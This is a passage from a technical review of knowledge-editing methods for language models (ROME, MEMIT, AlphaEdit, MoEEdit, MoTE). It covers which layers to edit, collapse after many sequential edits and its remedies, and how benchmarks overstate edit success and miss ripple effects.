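Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that causal tracing finds where a model stores facts. When they edited each layer of GPT-2 XL in turn, generalization was highest at layer 18, within the region that tracing had identified. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit.

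The two findings are compatible. Tracing and editing can both favour the middle layers on average, even if a fact's tracing results don't predict its editing results. An edit can also work at a layer that doesn't store the original fact, as long as it writes the new value into the residual stream at the subject's last token before later layers read from that position. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not that it did so before the edit.

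Later work supports choosing layers by trial. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports a new search for the best layers to edit in GPT-J and settles on 2 to 4, where MEMIT had used 3 to 8. Benz and colleagues found that tracing can point to different layers depending on how a fact is worded. Three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris led to layers 12, 16 and 20 in GPT-2 XL. For Elon Musk's birthplace, tracing pointed to layer 7, but editing layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, with results similar to those from editing layer 7.

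They also applied the output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, to see where the answer first appears. Before the edit, "South", the start of "South Africa", became the top prediction at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. The edited model therefore seems to process the new fact differently from the fact it learned in training. These are single examples, which Benz and colleagues offer as a starting point for larger studies.

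One can edit the same few hundred test facts at each candidate layer, compare the three measures, and use the best layer for the real edits. Tracing can still narrow the search to a region.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need a different method

Many of the largest current models are mixture-of-experts models, and ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't apply to them directly. Each layer holds many MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router has a vector *e*ₙ for each expert and computes the score *u*·*e*ₙ for the layer's input *u*. It selects the experts with the highest scores and turns these scores into weights *g*ₙ that add up to 1. The layer's output is

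*g*₁*W*₁*k*₁ + *g*₂*W*₂*k*₂ + …

with *g*ₙ = 0 for every expert that the router did not select.

Each expert needs its own update because it has its own matrices, so the same input produces a different key in each one. The updates also have to be chosen together, because only the weighted sum of the experts' outputs reaches the residual stream. Suppose two experts are active with weights 0.8 and 0.2, their keys have length 1, and the layer's output has to shift by *r*. Changing only the second expert would require shifting its output by 5*r*. The smallest combined change shifts the first expert's output by 1.18*r* and the second's by 0.29*r*, since 0.8 × 1.18 + 0.2 × 0.29 ≈ 1.

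An edit can also change which experts later routers select. Suppose a later layer picks one of two experts, with router vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input (1, 0.95) goes to the first expert. If an edit in an earlier layer shifts this input by (−0.05, 0.05), it becomes (0.95, 1) and goes to the second. A shift of about 5% thus replaces the layer's whole computation. Only the part of a shift along the router vectors can have this effect.

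### MoEEdit

*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, February 2026) extends AlphaEdit to mixture-of-experts models. It computes a separate projection *P*ₙ for each expert, using the expert's keys on the prompts to be preserved. Since the updates hardly change the layer's output on those prompts, later routers receive nearly the same inputs and select nearly the same experts.

Solving for all the experts together would normally require inverting a very large matrix. With 128 experts and keys of 1,000 dimensions, it would have 128,000 rows and columns, or about 16 billion entries. MoEEdit instead updates one expert at a time and holds the others fixed. If *r*ᵢ is the part of the desired output for fact *i* that is still missing without expert *n*'s update, *g*ᵢₙ is the expert's weight and *k*ᵢₙ is its key after projection, the expert's update before the final projection is

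Δₙ = (Σᵢ *g*ᵢₙ *r*ᵢ *k*ᵢₙᵀ)(Σᵢ *g*ᵢₙ² *k*ᵢₙ*k*ᵢₙᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹

This requires inverting a matrix with only 1,000 rows and columns. After 6–10 passes through the experts, further passes bring little improvement. (The paper's definition of *r*ᵢ does not subtract expert *n*'s own existing output, which would then count twice.)

Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, and compared the experts selected before and after the edits. The measure is again the Jaccard index, which the last column converts into a number of experts.

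| Method | Jaccard index, layers 11–40 | Experts kept, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.24–0.31 | 3 or 4 |
| MoEEdit without the projection | 0.73–0.74 | About 6.8 |
| MoEEdit | 0.87–0.90 | About 7.5 |

The projection helps, but most of the advantage over fine-tuning remains without it. Calculating a small update therefore seems to matter more for stable routing than restricting its direction, though fine-tuning changed one layer and MoEEdit changed five.

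### A faster method based on tensors

Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, published in May 2026, show that the joint solution doesn't need the huge matrix. For each fact, stack the keys of all the experts, multiplied by their weights, into one long column, and collect the columns in a matrix Ψ. An algebraic identity gives

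*R*Ψᵀ(ΨΨᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹ = *R*(Ψᵀ Ψ + λ*I*)⁻¹Ψᵀ

In the example above, the matrix to invert on the left has 128,000 rows, while the one on the right has only one row per fact. For a batch of 50 facts, the matrix on the right is 50 × 50.

Their method, MoTE, also saves time by solving only for the last edited layer and reusing the result in the earlier ones. By itself, this shortcut weakens the edits. When Maksimov and colleagues added it to MoEEdit's one-expert-at-a-time procedure on Qwen3-30B-A3B, efficacy fell from 97.9% to 83.5% and generalization from 86.5% to 69.8%.

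MoTE recovers most of this loss by assuming that the experts in a layer have much in common. It stacks their matrices into a three-dimensional tensor and uses a Tucker decomposition to find the main patterns across experts, inputs and outputs. It then restricts each expert's update to a mixture of a few shared matrices built from these patterns. The method solves only for the core, the small set of numbers that defines the shared matrices, and applies each expert's projection at the end.

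Reusing the same core across layers is hard to justify mathematically. Each layer has its own patterns, so the same core generally describes a different change in each layer, just as the same coordinates describe different directions in two models. MoTE gives the last layer the full core and earlier layers a half, a third and so on, so the last layer may produce most of the edit's effect.

### Results on models with 20 to 35 billion parameters

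Both studies made 1,000 CounterFact edits. The scores are percentages. Only Maksimov and colleagues report a time, which is how long the updates took to calculate.

| Model | Method and study | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit, Gu and colleagues | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit, Maksimov and colleagues | 96.9 | 38.8 | 80.9 | 469 |
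| GPT-OSS-20B | MoTE | 94.6 | 37.6 | 81.9 | 89 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit, Gu and colleagues | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit, Maksimov and colleagues | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 477 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoTE | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 77 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit, Maksimov and colleagues | 93.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 717 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoTE | 89.2 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 113 |

MoTE is five to six times as fast as MoEEdit, but the times leave out the search for the target values, which both methods need, so the speedup on a complete edit is smaller. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoTE's generalization is 3.9 points below MoEEdit's in the same study, but MoEEdit's own results differ by 7.6 points between the two studies. The larger gap on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, is better evidence that MoTE loses some accuracy in exchange for speed.

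Both methods generalize poorly on GPT-OSS-20B, where even fine-tuning reached only 58.4%. This may be because a paraphrase activates experts that the edit did not change. But the same model's generalization on zsRE was 59–68%, so the wording of the CounterFact prompts may also contribute.

The largest model that any of these studies edited is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, and the largest without experts is GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. Their results don't establish whether the methods would work on a model with more than 70 billion parameters. The computation needed for the algebra is probably not the main obstacle, since the matrix that MoTE inverts grows with the number of edits, not the number of experts. Finding the target values would take more computation, because every step of that search runs the model forward and backward.

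## What breaks as edits accumulate

Each edit changes a matrix that later edits and the rest of the model's behavior also depend on. The harm from one edit is usually too small to notice, but the combined harm from hundreds or thousands of edits can make the model useless.

### How the failure looks

A model edited one fact at a time usually loses some of the earlier edits first. Its scores on general tests then fall, and finally its output becomes unreadable. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues described a gradual phase of forgetting followed by an abrupt one. Newer studies find much the same, although the stages can occur at almost the same time. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. The edits and the model's scores on GLUE, a set of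 language-understanding tests, held up at first, but both deteriorated quickly after the tenth batch and had collapsed almost completely by the twentieth. In a longer run with AlphaEdit, the GLUE scores collapsed after 8,000 edits.

Some edits do damage much sooner. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their answers to medical exam questions. Each edit stored a written explanation of the right answer. The table shows percentage scores on three general tests: GSM8K (school maths problems), TriviaQA (factual questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the best of four endings, where guessing gives 25%).

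| Model and method | Test | Before | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | GSM8K | 77.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | HellaSwag | 79.2 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | GSM8K | 81.9 | 65.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | TriviaQA | 32.4 | 27.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | HellaSwag | 80.4 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | GSM8K | 77.9 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
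| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | GSM8K | 81.9 | 82.1 | 83.6 |

The Llama model edited with MEMIT produced random punctuation. For Qwen, the measured damage depended on the test. After 100 MEMIT edits, it could solve hardly any maths problems, yet its HellaSwag score had fallen by less than three points. HellaSwag requires ranking four given endings, which is easier than writing a long solution in which one bad step can spoil the rest. AlphaEdit left Qwen's maths intact, but the model's accuracy on medical questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell by 28.3%, a drop that tests far from the subject of the edits would have missed.

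In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied each edit separately. On Llama 3 8B and CounterFact, MEMIT collapsed after about 400 edits and AlphaEdit after about 4,000. After all 20,877 edits, MEMIT's efficacy was 50.95% and its specificity 49.05%. These add up to 100% because efficacy measures how often the new answer is more probable than the old one, while specificity measures how often the old answer is more probable on a different set of prompts. If a model's output doesn't depend on the subject, the same answer is more probable on both sets.

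### Collapse after a single edit

In rare cases, a single ROME edit ruins the model because of a near-zero denominator, as happened with the edit that placed China in Antarctica. This happens only when the subject is a single token and comes first in the prompt. Benz and colleagues tested each condition alone, and neither edit damaged the model. One edited "Sri Lanka", which came first but has more than one token, and the other edited "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is", where the subject is a single token but doesn't come first.

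Yang and colleagues traced the cause in 2024 to an inconsistency in ROME's code. The formula requires the same key throughout, but the code used the key averaged over texts with random words before the subject in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. These keys are normally similar, but a model's activations at the first token of a text are unlike those anywhere else, so the keys can differ greatly when the subject is the first token of the prompt. If the averaged key is (1, 1), the bare key is (1, −0.99) and *C* is the identity matrix, the denominator is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 instead of 2, and the update is about 200 times too large. Using the same key throughout prevents this.

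### Why the weights grow

Ordinary edits cause trouble by adding up. Suppose each edit changes a matrix by 1% of its original norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the changes are all at right angles to one another, the squares of their norms add, so 10,000 edits change the matrix by √10,000 × 1%, or 100% of its original norm. If they all point the same way, the total change is 100 times the original norm.

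Measured growth can be even larger. Zhang and colleagues found that MEMIT raised the norm in one layer of GPT-J from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and to 20,947 after 10,000.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain such growth by a feedback loop. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity, an edit that gives the key *k* the new value *v* changes the squared norm to

‖*W*′‖² = ‖*W*‖² + (‖*v*‖² − ‖*Wk*‖²) / ‖*k*‖²

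With *W* the identity, *k* = (1, 1) and *v* = (0, 2), as in the earlier ROME example, the edit raises the squared norm of *W* from 2 to 2 + (4 − 2)/2 = 3. The norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. Since the search for *v* starts from the old value *Wk*, a larger norm leads to longer new values, which increase the norm again. If every edit raised the squared norm by 0.1%, the norm would be 1.6 times its original value after 1,000 edits and 148 times after 10,000.

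Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the norm grew roughly exponentially in both Llama 3 and GPT-J when edited with MEMIT. Growth can't continue at that rate indefinitely, and in Zhang and colleagues' GPT-J figures, the norm grew 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits but less than fourfold over the next 8,000.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) derives upper limits on the growth in norm for three kinds of editor. If the editor takes no account of earlier edits, the limit is proportional to the number of edits, *t*. If it adds the keys of earlier edits to those it protects, the limit is proportional to 1 + log *t*, which is about 10 for 10,000 edits. Growth is slower in this case because the protected keys accumulate and make each update smaller than the last, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the editor always reaches the weights that solving for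 all the edits jointly would give, the limit doesn't depend on *t*.

These limits assume that the residuals, the changes each edit has to make to the layer's output, stay below a fixed size. The feedback loop violates this assumption, so linear growth can become exponential. The loop can also make an editor fail even if it protects earlier edits. In one of Liu, Liu and colleagues' runs, a version of MEMIT with such protection worked until around 6,000 edits, when its norm shot up and its test scores fell sharply.

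Norm growth is probably not the whole explanation. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues limited the length of the new values, the norm no longer exploded, but MEMIT still collapsed after about 1,500 edits.

### Damage to the strongest directions of the weights

Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to the direction of the changes. They apply the singular value decomposition to an MLP matrix and argue that general abilities depend on the pairs of input and output directions with the largest singular values, and that edits gradually destroy these pairs.

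The first test kept only the strongest pairs, which together make up 5% of the sum of all singular values. This preserved 62.6% of Llama 3 8B's original GLUE performance. The second test divided the pairs into ten groups, each holding a tenth of that sum, and added random noise of the same total size to one group at a time. The noise did severe damage in the strongest groups and almost none in the weakest three.

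The second test exaggerates the contrast. Because strong pairs have large singular values, fewer of them fit into a group. If the top group has 50 input directions and the bottom group has 1,500, the same total noise changes each direction in the top group about 5.5 times (√30) as much.

By the end of the 2,000 MEMIT edits, the matrix's strongest directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. But the overall similarity of the strongest part of the matrix dropped sharply only after about batch 15, whereas performance had been falling quickly since batch 10. The change in direction also doesn't show that the edits damaged the original directions, because they may only have made other directions stronger. For example, if the matrix is diag(2, 1) and an edit adds 10 to the second entry, the strongest direction switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the matrix still maps (1, 0) to (2,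 0). Growth in the norm alone can therefore change the strongest directions this much.

Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence with an intervention called REVIVE, which removes any part of an update that reads from or writes to a protected direction. For the matrix diag(10, 1) with the first direction protected, only the lower-right entry of an update would remain. When REVIVE protects the strongest 10% of directions, measured by the same sum, models survive far more edits. However, it also limits the growth of the weights. After 10,000 edits, the norm of the GPT-J matrix was 163 with REVIVE and 20,947 without it. REVIVE's success is therefore consistent with both the explanation that edits break models by damaging these directions and the explanation that they do so by making the weights grow too large.

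### Amplification along weak directions

Ren and colleagues study activations instead of weights. They find the directions along which a layer's activations vary over many texts, then compare the shift an edit causes along each direction with the usual variation there. A shift of 0.1 is 1% of the usual variation if activations vary by 10 along a direction, but ten times the usual variation if they vary by 0.01. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, activations vary about four million times as much along the strongest direction as along the weakest. The shift from a single edit often exceeds the usual variation along many weak directions, and in the worst case the total shift grows in proportion to the number of edits.

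Ren and colleagues then compared the median relative shift with the performance of the edited model. The shift's rank correlation with efficacy was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit, it was only −0.20, and none of the four performance measures correlated significantly with the shift. The correlations for MEMIT and ROME are weak evidence that the shift causes the damage, because both increase with the number of edits and would correlate anyway. Judging from the *p*-values, there were also only about nine measurements per method.

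### Do the two accounts conflict?

In one account, the damage comes from changes to strong directions, and in the other it comes from changes to weak ones. Both can be true, because the first concerns a weight matrix and absolute harm to the model, while the second concerns activations and relative change.

Suppose a layer's output usually varies by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, and an edit shifts it by 0.1 along each. The shifts are 1% and 100% of the usual variation. If later layers add the two coordinates, both shifts change the result equally. If later layers first multiply the second coordinate by 100, its shift changes the result 100 times as much as the other. The harm from a shift along a direction with little variation therefore depends on how heavily later layers weight that direction, which the relative shift doesn't measure.

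The two accounts imply opposite choices about where to place edits. REVIVE steers edits away from the strong directions of the matrix and into weaker ones, and this greatly reduces the damage. If weak directions were the main danger, it should make the damage worse. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their noise test on the output directions and again found the least harm in the weak groups. That test is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Protecting strong directions is therefore the better-supported choice. A direct test of the other account would shift the activations by equal amounts along strong and weak directions of variation and measure the rise in loss.

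### Remedies that change the weights

Norm anchoring, the remedy from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, breaks the feedback loop by rescaling every new value to the average length new values have in the unedited model. On Llama 3 8B, it delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500 and AlphaEdit's from 4,000 to beyond 21,000, so it works best together with AlphaEdit's other protections. Rescaling didn't noticeably weaken single edits.

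Shrinking or trimming each finished update helps less. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried four such methods on a version of AlphaEdit without protection for earlier edits, and each allowed only a few hundred more edits. Their own method calculates each new edit so that the result matches a joint solution for all edits so far. It measures every key and target in the unedited model, so earlier edits can't inflate later targets. The match is exact only for a single layer, or for several layers edited independently. The method also requires keeping a copy of the original weights.

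Null-space methods confine updates to directions that other keys don't use. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the directions of all earlier edits in this way. For the model's original knowledge, it penalizes changes along heavily used directions but doesn't forbid them. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with 500 long passages, AnyEdit, an earlier method for long texts, reduced scores on three GLUE tests almost to zero within 100 edits, while ManiEdit kept them within about two points of the originals throughout. Only a limited number of directions can be reserved, since every independent key uses up one dimension and a long passage needs several keys.

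The table shows the longest runs on CounterFact, with scores in percent.

| Method and study | Model | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT with REVIVE, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 20,000 in batches of 100 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 56.9 (89.7) |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 20,000 in batches of 100 | 97.5 | 87.2 | 57.7 (89.7) |
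| Norm anchoring, Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 20,877 one by one | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 (89.8) |
| Norm anchoring, Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20,877 one by one | 90.4 | 55.1 | 73.2 (86.2) |
| Joint-solution MEMIT, Liu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 one by one | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 (–) |

The edits last, but they damage the model's recall of other facts. On Llama, specificity falls from about 90% to 57–60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The last row isn't comparable with the others because it uses a stricter score, where an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. Its specificity was already only 11.3% after 1,000 edits.

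General abilities held up better. With REVIVE, Llama kept an average of 86% of its GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. With norm anchoring, most GLUE scores stayed stable over the full run, though the score on one paraphrase-recognition test declined. With joint-solution MEMIT, Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5% between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. That drop could easily be chance, because all the scores in that comparison are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test.

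### Storing edits outside the weights

One way to avoid accumulating damage to the weights is to change activations instead. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses text matching to check whether a prompt names an edited subject. If it does, a small network replaces the activation for that name in one layer. With 10,000 zsRE edits in Llama 2 7B, the model gave the new answer 97.9% of the time and answered 93.8% of paraphrases correctly. Its scores in maths, sentiment and inference hardly changed.

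These general tests rarely mention an edited subject, so the added network mostly stays inactive. Questions about *other* properties of the edited subjects are a harder test. Llama 2's answers to these questions stayed the same in 73.7% of cases, and Mistral 7B's in only 50.4%.

GRACE, another external store, saves replacement activations in a table. With 100 edits in Llama 2, it gave the new answer to 97.6% of the original prompts but only 0.24% of paraphrases. Adding stored facts to the prompt avoids this failure on paraphrases. On a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, Ren and colleagues' retrieval method reached 90% on both edited prompts and paraphrases, compared with 46% and 35% for AlphaEdit. However, it slows answers because the system has to search for facts and the model has to read a longer prompt.

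### Why results for one method disagree

AlphaEdit seems robust in some studies and fragile in others:

| Study | Model | Benchmark | Edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | zsRE | 10,000 in batches of 100 | 90.6% efficacy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | 10,000 in batches of 100 | 56.9% generalization, 52.3% specificity |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | zsRE | 19,086 one by one | 22.3% efficacy |
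| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | zsRE | 19,086 one by one | 97.3% efficacy |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | One by one | Failure after 2,000 |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | zsRE | 10,000 "simultaneous" | 12.1% efficacy |

The first two rows differ only in the benchmark. Most zsRE edits insert true answers, some of which the model already gives, while CounterFact edits insert false ones. The third and fourth rows differ only in the model. Batch size may matter too, because 10,000 edits in batches of 100 change the weights 100 times, while 19,086 edits made one at a time change them 19,086 times.

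The last row is the hardest to interpret. Liu, Song and colleagues call their edits simultaneous, but the methods they compare include ROME, which can only write one fact at a time. MEMIT reached 38.1% in the same test, although in earlier work it wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once with 98.9% efficacy by a more lenient measure. A claim that a method still works after 10,000 edits therefore means little without the model, benchmark, batch size and scoring rule.

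### Does model size matter?

There is little evidence on whether larger models tolerate more edits. Chen, Luo and colleagues tested Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, and MEMIT ruined both within 50 edits. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, TriviaQA scores fell by 3.5 points in the larger model and 6.2 in the smaller one, but losses on medical MMLU questions were almost equal, at 9.5% and 9.3%. The models come from different releases, and each was edited on questions it had answered wrongly, so size isn't the only difference. Qwen2.5-7B lost three times as much as either on the medical questions, which suggests that the model family can matter more than size.

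Ren and colleagues included Llama 2 13B and Qwen3-14B in their tests, but these also come from different families. A proper comparison would make the same edits to models of several sizes from one family, adjusting the method's settings for each size.

### When to stop and roll back

It helps to save the original weights and record the model's scores on every test before the first edit, then to keep a log of the edits and a copy of the edited matrices from each successful check. No study has established the best thresholds, so those in the table are cautious starting values.

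| How often | What to measure | When to roll back |
|---|---|---|
| Every edit | Size of the update and, for ROME, the denominator | Update over ten times its median size, or denominator under a tenth of its median |
| Every edit or batch | Norm of each edited matrix | 50% above the original |
| After 10, 25 and 50 edits, then every 50 | Perplexity on a fixed sample of ordinary text, and 20 long answers | Perplexity up by 5%, or any unreadable answer |
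| Every 100 edits | 200 earlier edits, including the oldest, and 1,000 unrelated prompts | Efficacy down by 5 points, or specificity by 4 |
| Every 500 edits, or every 100 for long texts | 1,000 questions each on maths, general facts and the subject of the edits | Any score down by 4 points |

The early checks are necessary because MEMIT had ruined Llama by the 50th medical edit. The limit on the norm would have stopped MEMIT on GPT-J long before the norm grew 53-fold. With REVIVE, the norm crossed that limit only between 4,000 and 6,000 edits. For a score near 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points, so two independent samples of that size would seldom differ by 4 points by chance, though samples of 200 questions often would.

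A series of small losses can go unnoticed if each score is compared only with the previous one, so the unedited model is a better baseline. Against that baseline, none of the CounterFact runs with 20,000 or more edits would have stayed within the specificity limit.

Rolling back means restoring the saved matrices, because trying to reverse an edit with another edit changes the weights again. The edits made since the last successful check are then reapplied in smaller groups. Any edit that causes the failure on its own is left out. If the edits fail only in combination, the model has reached its limit with that method, and the next step is to return to the original weights and write all the facts still needed in one joint solution. If that fails the same checks, the facts are stored outside the weights.

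## Testing what an edit does to related knowledge

An edited model can keep its scores on general tests and still give contradictory answers about the edited fact. It may name a company's new head correctly, name the old one when the question is asked differently, and no longer give the correct location of the company's headquarters. General benchmarks seldom include questions about the edited subject, so they miss these errors.

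### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses "ripple effects" to mean the other facts that have to change when one fact changes. Other papers, such as *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024), use the term for unwanted side effects.

Suppose the company Norvik makes the Orla phone and is based in Oslo, and an edit changes the company's head from Berg to Lind. The table uses this example to illustrate five of Cohen and colleagues' six criteria, and gives the scores for ROME on GPT-2 XL.

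| Question after the edit | Right answer | What it tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company does Lind lead? | Norvik | Logical consequence | 26.5% |
| Where was the head of Norvik born? | Lind's birthplace | Combination with a fact about Lind | 37.9% |
| Who leads the company that makes the Orla phone? | Lind | Combination with a fact about the phone | 37.7% |
| Who leads the Norvik Group? | Lind | Another name for the subject | At least 86.8% |
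| Where is Norvik's headquarters? | Oslo, as before | Other facts about the subject | 37.6% |

The sixth criterion applies when a question has several right answers. If an edit adds Lind to Norvik's board, for instance, the model should still name the other members.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. An edit that changed no other facts about the subject would therefore score 100% in the last row, but after ROME's edits the model answered more than 60% of these questions incorrectly.

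ROME changes what a layer returns for the key at the subject's last token, which probably explains much of this. A question about the maker of the Orla phone doesn't mention Norvik, so that key may never occur. A question about Norvik's headquarters does produce the key, and the new value pushes the model towards "Lind" even though the question is about a place.

When ROME failed these tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of the failures. It gave a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45% and a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. These models are old, and ROME did better on larger ones.

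### Multi-step questions and reasoning models

Newer methods have not solved the problem. Ren and colleagues tested consequences of edits, such as reversed relations and other names for the subject, and let the models answer freely. After a long series of zsRE edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer to 69.5% of the edited prompts but got only 8.6% of the consequences right.

One of the edited models was a reasoning model, a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. After a single edit, it got 18.0% of the consequences right with ROME and 8.9% with AlphaEdit, compared with 4.4% before editing and 41.9% with retrieval. In some cases the edited model began with the new answer, then returned to the old fact while reasoning, or made up an explanation to reconcile the two.

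Long reasoning gives an edit more chances to fail. Suppose the model gives the new version of an edited fact 90% of the time it mentions that fact. If it mentions the fact five times, and each mention is independent, it gives the new version all five times only 59% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested whether an edited model can apply a corrected medical fact to a new patient. After single AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 44–48% of the corrected exam questions and 31–33% of the new clinical scenarios. The questions are multiple-choice, and guessing among four options would score 25%. The model also got wrong 13–24% of the off-topic questions it had answered correctly before. Editing in an explanation along with the answer improved results by up to 11.3%.

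### How tests inflate success

Many editing benchmarks use teacher forcing, which means the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each token of the answer. Each prediction is scored separately. Suppose the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with one token per word, and the edited model would begin with "Albert". That first token is scored as wrong, but the model is then given "Wilhelm" and correctly predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen". It scores 67%, even though it would have given a different answer without the correct tokens.

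The usual tests also cut the output to the length of the right answer. One edited model was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon and produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The test keeps only "April 1st" and counts it as correct.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such help matters. They edited Llama 3 8B to correct its wrong answers to questions, applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, and GRACE and WISE store edits outside the original weights. Scores are percentages.

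| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Prompt includes a task instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No correct tokens supplied | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Output not cut to the target's length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

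Across three models and six methods, the average on these questions fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. The average on CounterFact also fell, from 96.5% to 55.7%, so the scoring matters more than the choice of questions.

The last row combines two kinds of failure. Some edited models add a false statement after the right answer, while others only repeat the answer or ramble. An unedited model may ramble too, so a fair comparison would also measure how often it does so on questions it answers correctly.

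The questions also have flaws. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that most benchmarks replace true answers with false ones, although earlier work had found it harder to correct a model's mistakes than to insert falsehoods. Some prompts also have no single right answer. For example, CounterFact accepts only "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, but a web search lists 13 professions for him.

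### Negated prompts and the shortcut critique

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an edit may only link the subject to the new answer, so that the model gives this answer regardless of what the rest of the prompt means. The paper compares this shortcut to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an input makes a model give a chosen output. In one example, an edit changes the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If the model has learned this as a fact, it should not continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

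Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on four benchmarks, with 2,000 edits each. They also reversed the experiment, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the ordinary one. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the new answer after MEMIT edits.

| Benchmark | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
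| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The result is less surprising given how these methods work. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Darrieux" can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" follows. The key is the same for both sentences, so only the later layers can account for the negation. In the reversed experiment, the search for the new value raises the probability of "English" after "is not", but the request doesn't include lowering it after "is".

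Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but the claim that every method fails on every benchmark is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, all nine methods gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts in Llama. The main results also lack a baseline from the unedited model, which may handle negation badly too. A small model that Hase and colleagues trained assigned inconsistent probabilities to statements and their negations before any edit. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) analyses only cases where the model found a suitable alternative to the negated answer. Applying the same filter would improve the editing test, which would then include only facts for which the unedited model avoids its usual answer after "is not".

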